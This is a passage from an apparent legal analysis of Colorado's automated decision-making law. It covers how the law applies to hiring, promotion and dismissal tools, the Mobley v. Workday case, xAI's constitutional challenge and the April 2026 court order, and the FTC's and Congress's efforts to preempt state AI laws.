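The date of the decision determines whether the act applies. If someone applies in December 2026 and the employer rejects her on January 5, 2027, she is entitled to an explanation. The act also requires employers to give notice before using the software, so an employer that already scores applicants with it in December would be wise to post the notice that month.

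### Which workplace tools does the act cover?

| Tool | Probably covered? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranking | Yes | Proof that a recruiter assessed the candidates independently |
| Video-interview scoring | Yes | Software that only transcribes or summarizes the answers |
| Computer-scored skills test | Yes | A score that has no effect on who gets the job |
| Promotion or pay model | Yes | A trivial role in the decision |
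| Performance score that leads to dismissal | Yes | A dismissal for an unrelated reason, such as theft |
| Shift scheduling | Usually not | Software that cuts some workers' hours because of a prediction |
| Job advertising | No | Nothing, though discrimination law may still apply |

Employers may be surprised that the law can cover a skills test that doesn't use AI. A typing test with a fixed answer key processes personal data and computes a score, which is enough to meet the law's definition if the employer uses the score in choosing someone.

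For ranked lists, the adopted rules depend heavily on what the decision-maker saw. In an example that Staney quotes, a hiring manager looks at each candidate's AI score but also reviews work samples and interviews everyone. The state still presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

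Under the rules, another factor is whether the manager had enough time for a real review. If a recruiter gets through 300 ranked résumés in three hours, she spends 36 seconds on each, and her employer would struggle to prove that she assessed them independently. As Staney points out, employers bought these tools so that recruiters could work faster. The employers who save the most time will therefore find the presumption hardest to rebut.

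A recruiter who pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five is probably using a covered tool, for the same reasons as a landlord who asks a chatbot to rank tenants.

Seyfarth lists scheduling among the routine operations that the law excludes, but the statute excludes it only if it does not materially influence pay or access to the job. Software that fills next week's shifts according to workers' stated availability is exempt. If it gives fewer hours to people it predicts will arrive late, it affects their pay and is probably not exempt.

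The act also excludes "search", which could matter to recruiters who look for candidates in an online database. The word appears in a list with advertising and content moderation, so legislators probably meant ordinary search engines, but an employer might argue that it covers searches for people. A candidate whom the software ranked far down the results would not know that the recruiter had searched.

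### Eighty-seven applicants for one job

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law includes a hiring example. Employer A has 87 applicants and uses a covered tool to choose ten for interviews. The tool draws on a *consumer report*, the federal term for a report on a person from a company that collects information about people, such as a background-check firm. The other 77 have each had an adverse outcome, so Employer A owes each of them a disclosure. If it chose the ten on February 1, 2027, it would have until March 3 to provide the disclosures.

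Because Employer A based its decision partly on a consumer report, it also has duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must normally give her a copy and a summary of her rights. After rejecting her, it must send a notice that names the reporting company and explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

Under the draft, Employer A could also use its federal notice to meet Colorado's notice requirement, as a landlord could. To do so, it would have to send the notice within thirty days and add instructions for requesting details about the tool and exercising the applicant's rights.

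Employer A would not have to give the principal reasons for the rejection or describe the tool's role. If the tool had read only the applicants' own résumés, there would have been no federal notice, and each of the 77 letters would have needed both the reasons and the description.

This part of the draft is open to challenge. The statute requires every deployer to describe the decision and the tool's role. Even creditors can substitute a federal notice only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. The attorney general may issue "guidance" on how the state and federal notices interact, but an applicant could argue that guidance cannot remove a statutory requirement.

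Employer A may owe more than 77 notices. The draft's example ends when the employer chooses ten interviewees, but nine of them will presumably be rejected too. If the interviewers can see the candidates' scores, the adopted presumption would apply to the final choice, and the employer might owe nine more notices, for a total of 86 for one vacancy. It could reduce this risk by hiding the scores from the interviewers once it has chosen the ten.

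Sending nothing would be riskier, because at $20,000 each the maximum penalty for 77 missing notices is $1.54 million.

Any of the 77 could also ask for a human review, but someone else might already have taken the job by the time they won, as with Ana's apartment.

### Promotion, pay and dismissal

In the draft's promotion example, Employer B's software recommends against promoting a software developer, based on a coding test and her performance evaluation scores from the past six years. Two people review the recommendation, and she does not get the promotion. Employer B must still send her a disclosure, so under the draft, human review alone does not exempt a tool from the act.

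The sample letter would tell her that an automated system was involved, that two people reviewed the decision, and that the principal reasons were her evaluation scores and her test score. It doesn't give the scores, although elsewhere the same draft would require an employer to disclose a score if it was one of the principal reasons. The sample is only part of a letter, so the scores could appear in the rest, but an employer that copied it word for word might not comply.

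An employee cannot use the right of correction to dispute a manager's low opinion of her work, because the statute exempts opinions, scores and "protected evaluations". She can still correct a factual mistake, such as a colleague's test result that was put in her file.

The act covers decisions about compensation, so an employer that uses a model to set raises should give notice. It is less clear whether the employer must explain a small raise. An adverse outcome includes a decision that "materially reduces or restricts" someone's compensation. A pay cut meets that test, and withholding a bonus probably does. But if a worker gets a 2 percent raise while similar colleagues get 4 percent, her pay has still gone up. She would have to rely on the separate test for materially worse terms and argue that the difference fundamentally altered her compensation.

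A dismissal is an adverse outcome. Suppose a warehouse scores its packers every week and fires the slowest 5 percent each quarter. Each dismissal counts as a decision, unlike the weekly scores, and the worker should receive an explanation within thirty days. Under the draft, the warehouse would have to suspend the dismissal during a human review where possible. Keeping someone on the payroll for a few more weeks is easier than holding a vacancy open, so dismissed workers may benefit from this rule more than applicants.

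Workers may have trouble getting a review because the draft's examples of a "basic human need" that would justify a review concern housing. A worker could argue that she needs a job to pay for food and rent, but an employer would reply that she can find another job. The draft also prohibits retaliation against people who use their rights, which matters more to current employees than to applicants.

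### What an employer needs from its vendor

Employers often depend on their software vendors to explain a rejection. Fisher Phillips warned in August that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor could not give the principal reasons for an individual result. This reading of the draft is fair for most tools but slightly too broad, because an employer relying on a federal notice would not have to give those reasons.

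The August draft would require vendors to list the types of decisions their tools are meant for and the types they are unsuitable for. Vendors would also have to describe the training data in enough detail to show whether it included biometric data, which may particularly interest employers that use video-interview software. A vendor that withheld information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so.

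The draft advises vendors to help explain the reasons behind a result but doesn't require it, so an employer needs to require those reasons in its contract. The employer would also be wise to require the version number behind each score, the names of the data sources, and help with corrections.

The contract also needs to match how the employer will use the tool. If a vendor sells a score only for hiring and the employer uses it to decide whom to lay off, the employer may have to explain the layoffs without the vendor's help and answer for any discrimination.

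### Small employers

A bakery with eight workers is a deployer if it chooses a cashier from a job site's ranked list. For a small landlord, the main change from the 2024 Act is the duty to keep records.

If a rejected applicant asked a small bakery for a human review, the bakery's size would count in its favor, since the owner may be the only person available to do it. An owner who reads ten applications herself can avoid most of the law's requirements by turning off the job site's ranking of applicants. But she first has to notice the ranking, and some employers may become deployers under the law without realizing it.

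Small employers also have to consider Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, which has no minimum employer size. The main federal laws on job discrimination generally apply only to employers with at least fifteen employees, or twenty for age claims.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Suppose 40 of Employer A's 87 applicants were aged 40 or over, and the tool chose two of them (5 percent) and eight of the 47 younger applicants (17 percent). With numbers this small, the gap could be chance, but similar results across many vacancies could support a disparate impact claim. None of the 77 notices would have to mention the gap. The August draft would let employers include overall statistics on a tool's results but not require them.

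The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, used to look for such patterns. In January 2025, it removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on disparate impact. In an internal memo that September, the EEOC told staff to close by the end of the month any complaints based only on disparate impact.

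Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the order did not repeal any law. Unlike the EEOC, though, an applicant usually cannot demand an employer's hiring records before a lawsuit, so she may now have to find a lawyer willing to file a case before either of them has seen the data. Colorado's Civil Rights Division can still investigate complaints under state law.

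### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known case on whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs after he applied through Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

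In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated some of their hiring work to it. Mobley alleged that the software rejected some candidates and recommended others, as a company's hiring staff traditionally do. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, before it changed its policy.

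In May 2025 Lin let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. The group could be enormous. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. The 2024 and 2025 rulings let the case continue, but neither found that the software discriminated or that Workday was liable.

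The California trial judge's reasoning could matter in Colorado, although her ruling does not bind courts there. If Colorado courts read the ADMT Act as making developers liable in their own right, an applicant will not have to prove that the vendor was the employer's agent. If they decide that the act only divides liability that other laws already impose, the applicant may need an argument like Mobley's to hold the vendor liable.

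She should at least start with more information than Mobley, who had to infer the software's role from the number and timing of his rejections.

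## What does the xAI lawsuit mean for the old law and the new one?

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court in Denver to stop him from enforcing the 2024 Act against it. No judge has ruled on whether the 2024 Act was constitutional. But since April 27 a court order has barred the attorney general from enforcing that act or its replacement, the ADMT Act, and the order will probably still apply when the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

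### Six claims against the 2024 Act

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has six counts. xAI sued as a developer. It described Grok as a high-risk system because customers use it in consequential decisions, and it gave screening résumés and processing mortgage documents as examples of what Grok can do.

In its first count, xAI argues that it makes editorial choices when it selects training data, rewards some answers over others and writes Grok's standing instructions, and that the First Amendment protects these choices as it protects the design of a video game. It says the duty of reasonable care would have forced it to retrain or constrain Grok, which would have changed the answers users received. It also argues that the act favored one viewpoint, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity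 or redress past discrimination. A law that favors a viewpoint must normally pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

This claim depends on a broad reading of the act. xAI says the act targeted "raw statistical imbalances", but its definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Discrimination laws have also long restricted how businesses choose tenants and employees, even when the choice is expressed as words or a score. Still, xAI has a better argument than a tenant-screening company would, because the same Grok model writes essays and ranks applicants, and retraining it for one purpose could change what it does for the other.

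The second count concerns the discrimination risks that developers had to disclose to customers, the public and the attorney general. Courts apply a lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, to some required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. xAI says Colorado's disclosures were neither, because a developer would have had to adopt the state's contested idea of discrimination to write them. To show the controversy, it cites "active litigation", including Mary Louis's case against SafeRent, although that case settled in 2024. xAI suggests that Colorado could test AI models itself and publish the results. That would be less intrusive, but it would need far more money than legislators have given the Department of Law.

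Two more counts concern interstate commerce. The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI gives the example of a health-care company with no Colorado office that uses Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting another state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to ban every state law that has effects elsewhere, but it left more room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions "by those with no connection to the State". xAI has customers in Colorado, so it may struggle to make that argument. In the other count, xAI argues that the cost of changing a national product clearly exceeded any local benefit. It notes, correctly, that the act contained no findings that AI was causing discrimination.

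xAI also calls the act too vague to give fair notice. It asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes and what makes a report of discrimination "credible". These are fair questions, but its complaint that the act never defined "reasonable care" is weaker, because courts apply that standard routinely in negligence cases.

The last count relies on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits the government's power to treat people differently by race. xAI argues that a developer could have escaped the duty of care by building its model to increase diversity. But the exemption covered only systems used for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, so it would not have protected a tool that favored some applicants over others in the final choice.

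Colorado has not responded to any of these claims in court. Weiser's answer was due on June 12, but the April order suspended the deadline. xAI quotes his remark that the act was "really problematic". The remark would have made it awkward for him to defend the act, though a badly designed law can still be constitutional.

### The Justice Department joins

On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important to the public. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order.

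In its announcement, the Justice Department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, widened the case by challenging the duties of deployers, since xAI had challenged only those of developers. The department argues that a business that must watch for unequal results, and faces penalties for them, will adjust its tool by race until the gaps disappear.

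Some businesses might have done that. But a landlord can also reduce a gap without using anyone's race. For example, she could have the score count housing vouchers, as Mary Louis wanted.

### What the court ordered on April 27

Some accounts call the order a restraining order, while others stress Weiser's promise not to enforce the act. The order began as an agreement between the parties. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that they jointly asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might replace the act before it took effect. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished his rules.

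Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then turned the agreement into a binding order, which lasts longer than that promise. Its main terms, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces them, are:

- The attorney general may not start an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would protect xAI while the case continues.
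- This applies to the 2024 Act and to any law "replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session.
- xAI must request the injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after final adoption of the rules.
- All other deadlines wait until the court has ruled on that request.

Chung gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win.

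The order almost certainly covers the ADMT Act, because legislators passed it on May 12 and the parties had suspended the case to wait for such a bill. Someone could still argue that it was not "enacted during this legislative session", since Polis signed it on May 14, one day after the session was due to end.

If the 28 days began when the attorney general adopted his rules on November 19, xAI has until December 17 to file. The court is therefore very unlikely to rule in time for enforcement to begin on January 1. Businesses will have to give people notices and explanations from that date, but the attorney general will not yet be able to act against those that don't.

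Suppose the court rules on April 30, 2027. The order would then block enforcement over violations that happened through May 14. Ana, the renter in the earlier example, should have received her letter by April 3. If the property company never sent it, the attorney general could not pursue that missed deadline even later in the year, because the protection depends on when the violation happened. He or his successor might argue that the company was still violating the act on May 15 because it had not sent the letter, but the order does not address this.

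The order protects every landlord, bank and employer, not just xAI, although xAI's complaint asks for an injunction only for itself. If xAI wins a preliminary injunction on those terms, other businesses will lose their protection fourteen days after the ruling. The order will bind Jena Griswold when she becomes attorney general, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

Chung also found that the pause would not harm people outside the case. That finding was reasonable for a law the state was about to replace. It is less convincing for the ADMT Act, because renters and job applicants cannot enforce the act's notice and review duties themselves. Griswold could ask the court to narrow the order.

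### The 2024 Act from June 30 to December 31, 2026

The 2024 Act's duties began on June 30 and its repeal has not yet taken effect, although many summaries treat the Act as gone since May. Under section 5 of SB 26-189, the new act "takes effect January 1, 2027", except for a short list of provisions that took effect at once. The repeal, in section 1, is not on that list. The new act does not suspend the old duties in the meantime.

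Weiser has promised not to enforce the 2024 Act, but a landlord who uses a high-risk screening tool without an impact assessment is still violating it on paper. Lawyers such as those at Morrison Foerster have treated the act as having no force, which matches businesses' experience but not the act's text.

The April order makes this gap mostly harmless for businesses. It covers every violation in those six months, so while it stands, the attorney general cannot penalize businesses for those violations after the repeal. Nobody else could enforce the 2024 Act. The gap could still matter in a contract dispute. If a software company had promised a bank that it would comply with all applicable laws, the bank could argue that the company broke its promise by withholding documents that the 2024 Act required.

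### Which claims could xAI bring against the ADMT Act?

| Claim | What the ADMT Act changed | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction of speech | No duty of care or diversity exemption | Mostly gone |
| Compelled disclosure | No reports on discrimination; product documentation remains | Weaker, but usable |
| Reach beyond Colorado | Developers owe documents only to deployers doing business in Colorado | Weaker |
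| Burden on interstate commerce | No duty that would require retraining a model | Much weaker |
| Vagueness | Some old wording remains, with new undefined terms | Usable |
| Equal protection | No diversity exemption or duty to prevent unequal results | Mostly gone |

The new law drops both provisions that the Justice Department attacked. The department or xAI could still argue that the new law's section on discrimination liability pushes developers to adjust their models. But xAI named existing discrimination laws as a less restrictive alternative to the 2024 Act, and the new law relies on those laws. xAI also described those laws inconsistently, in one place as prohibiting intentional discrimination and in another as prohibiting "discriminatory outcomes".

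The new law's disclosure requirements are the most likely target of a further challenge. A developer must still give its customers a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses". The 2024 Act contained the same phrase, and xAI has already attacked it as vague. xAI could also argue that calling a use harmful is an opinion, and that the state may not force it to express one.

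Colorado would have a better defense of the new law than of the old one. The new law requires documentation that describes a particular product to the businesses that use it, and developers no longer have to publish their views on discrimination. Much of this documentation resembles a manual, and xAI's own complaint lists "instructions for safe product use" among the disclosures that courts have accepted as purely factual.

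A California case also favors Colorado. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it was likely to win. Colorado requires less, because developers need only describe categories of training data to their customers, as far as they know them. The ruling does not bind a court in Colorado, and xAI appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported the disclosure law there in July.

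Landlords and employers could bring their own challenge to the requirement that they explain refusals. They would have difficulty arguing that such a requirement is unusual, since federal law has long required lenders to do the same. They might have more success challenging details in the attorney general's rules, such as a duty to name the original source of each piece of data.

### xAI's next step

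The docket, last updated on November 16, lists no answer from Colorado, no request for an injunction and no amended complaint. The only activity since April was a lawyer withdrawing in October. xAI now has to decide whether to challenge the new law.

To challenge the new law, xAI would have to show that the law applies to Grok, which is harder than it was in April. xAI's consumer terms already prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as credit, jobs and housing, so the public version of Grok may fall under the new law's exclusion for general chatbots. Its business terms contain no such express ban, and xAI told the court that it was gaining customers who would use Grok to help make decisions on lending, insurance and housing. But because the new law limits developers' documentation duties, xAI may have to tell the court that it sells Grok for these decisions. That would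 make it harder for xAI to deny responsibility if a customer's use of Grok led to a discrimination claim.

xAI could instead drop the case. The order would probably end if the Justice Department dropped out too, and the attorney general could then enforce the ADMT Act without waiting for a ruling.

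## Can the FTC or Congress override state AI laws like Colorado's?

Congress could override most of Colorado's law by statute but has not done so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has much less power. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that names Colorado's revised act as a law that might lead companies to deceive their customers. The statement does not bind the state, and a landlord or employer who ignored the act because of it would be taking a large risk.

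### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he objected to a "patchwork" of fifty sets of state rules and singled out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 Act. He wrote that the Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

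An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. As ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained a week later, state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Trump gave federal officials these tasks:

| Who | Task | Deadline | What could bind Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | A court ruling |
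| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Nothing in the list itself |
| Commerce Department | Set conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Conditions the state accepts with the money |
| FTC | Explain when the FTC Act preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | A valid rule or a court ruling |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | A valid rule |
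| White House advisers | Draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws | None | An act of Congress |

The Justice Department set up its task force in January and joined xAI's lawsuit in April.

### What the FTC has proposed

The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. Moriarty (2026) writes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that some observers assumed the agency had given up because Colorado had replaced its AI Act. Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan.

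On July 1, seven weeks after Governor Polis signed the ADMT Act, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The commission had no members from the opposing party. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims. It did not mention that legislators had just rewritten the act.

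The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to the new law, giving "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as an example of a law that might tempt a company to steer its system's output. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* connects this example to section 6-1-1707 of the ADMT Act, which covers liability for discrimination. The FTC therefore objects to the new law as well as to the Colorado regulations at the center of the dispute, which Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, fairly describes as "already repealed".

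The official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists it as a proposal and gives no effective date. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to use its existing powers. The headline of PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) therefore overstates what the policy statement could do.

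The proposal may still affect what companies do, because an FTC investigation is expensive even if no enforcement action follows. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the risk would extend to businesses that build on or adjust another company's model. A tenant-screening company that fine-tunes a general model might have to worry about both the FTC and Colorado.

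### How could obeying a state law deceive anyone?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A business deceives people if a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The FTC applies this to AI in five steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what the user asks for as accurately as they can.
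2. Customers reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other aim is likely to mislead them.
4. A company can deceive its customers even if it steers the system in order to obey a state law.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5, so federal law overrides it.

Suppose a company sells landlords a score as the best available prediction of whether a renter will pay. It fears discrimination claims in Colorado, so it secretly raises some groups' scores, knowing that this makes the predictions worse. A landlord who buys the score isn't getting what the company promised, so the FTC would have a plausible case against the company.

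The FTC would have a much weaker case against Colorado, because neither the 2024 Act nor the ADMT Act required the company to keep the change secret. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by being truthful about its model's aims. It would want the disclosure to be prominent, so a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. But if a company can obey both federal and Colorado law by telling its customers what it has done, Colorado has not forced it to deceive them.

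The theory also assumes that reducing a gap between groups makes the output less true. Sometimes it does, but counting Mary Louis's housing voucher would have changed her SafeRent score and probably made it a better predictor of whether the landlord would get paid.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC does not treat a model's "hallucinations" (false answers caused by the limits of the technology) as deceptive in themselves, but a company could violate section 5 by misrepresenting how often they happen.

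### Objections to the FTC's theory

Congress sometimes includes a clause in a statute that displaces state law, but the FTC concedes that the FTC Act has none. The agency therefore has to argue that the act preempts state law by implication. In the proposal, it relies only on the general rule that federal regulation displaces state laws to the extent that they conflict with it.

Courts find an implied conflict in two main situations. One is *impossibility preemption*, where nobody can obey both laws. This argument fails if disclosure satisfies the FTC. ICLE, a market-oriented research group, told the agency that it knew of no relevant state AI law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. ICLE did not endorse the state laws as good policy, so its view is more persuasive than the same point from a group that campaigned for them.

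*Obstacle preemption* applies when a business can obey both laws, but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Moriarty notes that later decisions have narrowed this approach and that at least one conservative justice wants to abandon it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

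The FTC's best argument is probably one that Arnold & Porter sketch. A developer who fears liability may alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to customers, so a state law can make hidden distortion more likely without requiring it. This worry is reasonable, but the same argument would apply to Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. Title VII puts employers under similar pressure over their software, and Congress itself wrote disparate impact into it. It would be odd if Congress had meant the FTC Act to forbid states from creating the same pressure.

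In joint comments, EFF (2026) and two other technology policy groups, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EPIC (2026) argued that the agency had not shown how complying with such laws deceives anyone. An agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, if Congress has authorized it to write one. The FTC can write rules on deceptive practices, but it would need to define the practice, show that it was widespread and defend the rule in court.

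A court could also settle this question without an FTC rule. The FTC might sue a screening company over an altered score, or a software vendor facing a discrimination claim in Colorado might argue that the FTC Act protects it. In either case, a judge would decide whether the federal and state laws conflict, and the FTC's opinion would not be binding.

The theory's first step, about what AI companies implicitly promise, also has a weakness. Moriarty points to *International Harvester*, a 1980s case in which the FTC refused to treat pure silence as deception because doing so would expand that concept "virtually without limits". The new theory avoids this problem only if selling an AI system amounts to promising that it has no aims besides accuracy. That may describe some chatbot advertising, but it fits less well when a vendor has advertised its hiring tool as designed to comply with discrimination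 law.

In its comments, EFF also raises a First Amendment objection, arguing that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. If xAI is right in its lawsuit against Colorado that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about how to train its model, the FTC may also have trouble policing those choices. The agency could answer that it is regulating misleading sales claims rather than the model's output. That is a good answer when the company has made a specific claim, but a weaker one when the FTC has to infer the claim.

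### Does a disclosure law fit the theory?

Trump asked the FTC to address state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Most of the ADMT Act doesn't require this. Ana's property company can post its notice, explain the refusal and tell her that she scored 540 without changing the score, and a human reviewer can overrule the score without changing it either. The statute also exempts scores from the right of correction. Removing another woman's eviction from Ana's file would change her score, but only by making it more accurate.

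Colorado's duties for developers may help a company satisfy the FTC. A vendor that has adjusted its score could disclose the adjustment to landlords in the documentation that Colorado already requires. That might not be enough, because the FTC also considers what people, such as employees, expect when a business uses AI on them. The notice Colorado requires before a decision doesn't have to describe what a tool measures, so the vendor might have to arrange for a fuller notice.

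The exception is section 6-1-1707. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC worries that the revised law could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. The section does put pressure on developers, but the FTC describes it too broadly, since developers are not liable for uses they neither intended nor sold the tool for. Because the section relies on earlier discrimination laws, a landlord could still be liable under those laws if a court struck it down. The FTC's theory would also give the court no reason to strike down the requirements for notices, explanations and reviews.

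Other parts of the executive order threaten the disclosure duties more directly. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, so it would first have to find authority over AI models in its existing statutes. A standard for models would also bear more on developers' documentation than on a landlord's letter to a rejected renter.

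### The Commerce Department's list and federal money

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide the Justice Department's lawsuits and the funding restrictions. According to S&P Global, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to the commerce secretary on February 19 asking him to include Colorado's act and New York's law on advanced AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected Colorado's 2024 Act to be on the list.

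It is unclear whether the department ever published the list. Some websites say it came out on March 11, but they give the wrong date for the FTC's statement, and no official copy seems to be available. A list from March could have included the 2024 Act but not the ADMT Act, which legislators did not introduce until May.

The money at stake comes mainly from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections. Trump ordered the department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain leftover funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". S&P Global estimates that billions of dollars in broadband money are affected nationally. The order itself did not take any money from Colorado.

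Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law might have to agree not to enforce it while receiving the money. Such an agreement would affect Colorado more than a state where consumers can sue, because Colorado consumers cannot enforce the law themselves. But Colorado could refuse the money, and an agency cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorized.

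### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could avoid most of these legal difficulties by passing a preemption law, but it has rejected the broadest proposals. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year, before Trump issued his executive order, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

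In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a narrower approach in their draft of a Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). States could still regulate the *use* of AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

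Colorado's duties for landlords, employers and banks concern how tools are used, so they would probably survive. The developers' duties are more open to challenge. Requiring developers to describe a finished product to its buyers does not control how they build it, but a developer might argue that requiring a description of its training data does. Many covered tools, such as simple points formulas, may not be AI models.

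LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the plan as the FRONTIER Act. It would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Wrongful rejections of renters based on tenant scores are a different kind of problem, and the bill would leave Colorado's rules on them largely alone.

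In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Trump can still veto bills, so a preemption law would normally need both his signature and Democratic votes. His executive order asks for a proposal that spares some state laws, including those on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI. The exception for government use might protect Colorado's rules on public benefits, but not its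 rules for private landlords or employers. Democrats would have little reason to give up those rules without federal protections in return, so a compromise that lets states regulate the use of AI looks more likely than a general ban on state AI laws.

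## How does Colorado's law compare with other states' AI laws?

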